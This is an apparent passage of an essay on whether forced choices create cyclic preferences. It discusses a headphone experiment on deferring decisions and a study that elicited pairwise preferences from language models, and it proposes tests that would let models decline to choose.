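When people have to choose between things they can't compare, they may appear to have cyclic preferences that they don't have. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that inconsistent choices often arise in this way. In one story, the economist Thomas Schelling went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't decide and went home with neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

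Take the goods A+, A and B again, where A+ is A with a little extra and the agent can't compare B with either of them. If the agent has to choose from each pair, it takes A+ over A. Suppose it tosses a coin for each of the other two pairs. One time in four, it takes B over A+ and A over B, which forms a cycle with its choice of A+ over A. If it could decline to choose, it would decline both pairs that include B, and the cycle would never appear.

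If these choices were real trades, an agent with A+ would swap it for B and then B for A, losing the small extra that A+ has over A. The keep-what-you-hold rule would prevent this if the agent could keep A+.

### Choosing headphones

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested the idea on people at the University of St Andrews. They used five pairs of headphones with similar prices but different strengths, such as a better-known brand or a wireless connection. Each participant saw all 26 possible menus of two to five pairs. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now".

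One participant in four won a pair of headphones from a menu drawn at random. A winner who had postponed choosing from that menu had to choose then, and paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. Postponing cost an average of about half a penny per menu in the second experiment, because participants paid only if they won and that menu was drawn. Changing an earlier choice cost a winner £4 or £6.

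The researchers counted a person as consistent if their choices contained no reversals or longer cycles.

| | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, both experiments | 128 | 154 |
| Consistent | 57% | 71% |
| Consistent, less the share expected from random choice | 57% | 61% |
| Consistent, among the most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Consistent, among the least decisive third | 47% | 78% |

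If forcing people to choose made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 57% and 71% would arise about 2% of the time (p = 0.018). Each experiment showed a 14-point gap, but neither was large enough to be convincing alone. The inconsistencies were mild. In both groups, removing an average of less than one choice per person would have made the remaining choices perfectly consistent.

People who postpone make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who chose at random from the same menus and subtracted the share who were consistent. This reduces the gap in consistency from 14 points to 4. The correction may go too far, since it discounts almost all of the consistency of the few people who postponed nearly everything, but it suggests that much of the original gap came from making fewer choices.

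The results by personality are more persuasive. Having to choose made almost no difference to people who said they found decisions easy, but a large difference to those who said they found them hard. One would expect this if the second group had incomplete preferences. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after making their choices, so a frustrating session might have affected their answers.

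Among the people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. Excluding everyone's first five menus narrows the gap from 14 points to 8. Having to choose may have led people to work out what they liked. If so, a long forced sequence could gradually make an agent more consistent, provided the agent remembers what it has learned.

Two more findings call for caution. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 58 people, more than a third of the group that could postpone, because they had postponed even when the menu contained only one pair of headphones. The researchers report that including them strengthens the main results, but people who postpone that often also make fewer choices. In a separate experiment with 15 pairs of lotteries, the two groups were about equally consistent overall, although people who postponed some choices were more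 consistent than the rest.

Forcing people to choose probably makes indecisive people less consistent, then, but the effect on everyone taken together is small and uncertain.

### Only "A" or "B"

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models forced choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B".

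The researchers asked about each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Using both orders keeps a bias towards one answer label from looking like a preference for an outcome. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, so it would appear to have no preference between them.

The larger models were more consistent. For the largest, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1%. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers to the three pairs are cycles.

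The cycle rate puts a rough limit on how often a model chooses by coin toss. If a model has firm, consistent preferences about at least two of the three pairs in a trio, a coin toss for any remaining pair can't produce a cycle. If it tosses a coin for two or three of the pairs, the chance of a cycle is one in four. A cycle rate below 1% therefore means that the model tosses a coin for two or more pairs in fewer than 4% of trios. So forcing the largest models to choose did not create many cycles.

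But the outcomes varied widely, which makes cycles less likely. Most people could also rank a parrot, a house fire and a cure for cancer without contradicting themselves, whereas the headphones were deliberately hard to choose between. The two results are also not directly comparable, because a single inconsistency was enough to put a person in the inconsistent group. Five pairs of headphones make ten possible trios, so a model with a 1% chance of a cycle in each trio would have about a 10% chance of at least one cycle, if the chances were independent. Asking models about outcomes as closely matched as the headphones would be a harder test.

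The low rate of cycles also doesn't show that the models can compare all the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive answers, which they interpret as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. But a model that would decline to compare a parrot with property rights for AIs if it could still has to print a letter. If some small feature of the wording leads it to choose the same option each time, its answers will be decisive and consistent. The test can't distinguish this from a real preference, because the model has no way to indicate that it lacks one.

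To test whether forced choice creates cycles, researchers could give the same models the same pairs twice, once with only "A" and "B" as answers and once with a third, "no preference either way". They should compare cycles only among the trios that a model answers in full both times, to avoid the problem that complicates the headphone results. If the forced cycles mostly involved pairs for which the model chose the third answer when it could, forcing the choice probably created them. If the same cycles remained when the model was free to decline, they would be better evidence of cyclic preferences.

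The third answer might need to carry a small penalty. Without one, models trained to be cautious could give that answer to nearly every question, leaving few choices to compare.

### What a forced answer costs

In these tests, the researchers required the model to state a preference but gave it nothing to trade. A model that chooses the parrot doesn't receive a parrot or give anything up. The researchers also sampled the answers independently, so what the model chose in one question didn't become its holding in the next. Without holdings that carry over, there is no series of exchanges, and a cycle in the answers can't make the model poorer.

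The headphone experiment differed because a winner took home the headphones and paid for postponing. But each person received goods from only one menu, so nobody could go around a cycle and lose money at every step.

A forced answer becomes a forced exchange when a program acts on it and carries the result forward, as in the company that has to replace its cleaners every month. Researchers could create such exchanges by simulating the shops that sell three spoiling goods. In half of the runs, a model would deal with the shop that offers renewal, and in the other half with the shop that doesn't. The researchers would then compare how much the model loses because of its preferences in each half.

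To identify cyclic preferences, researchers would have to repeat the runs and ask the model to explain its reasoning, because a model that chose at random or miscalculated would also sometimes pay too much. A model with cyclic preferences should keep paying too much after someone shows it the cheaper route.
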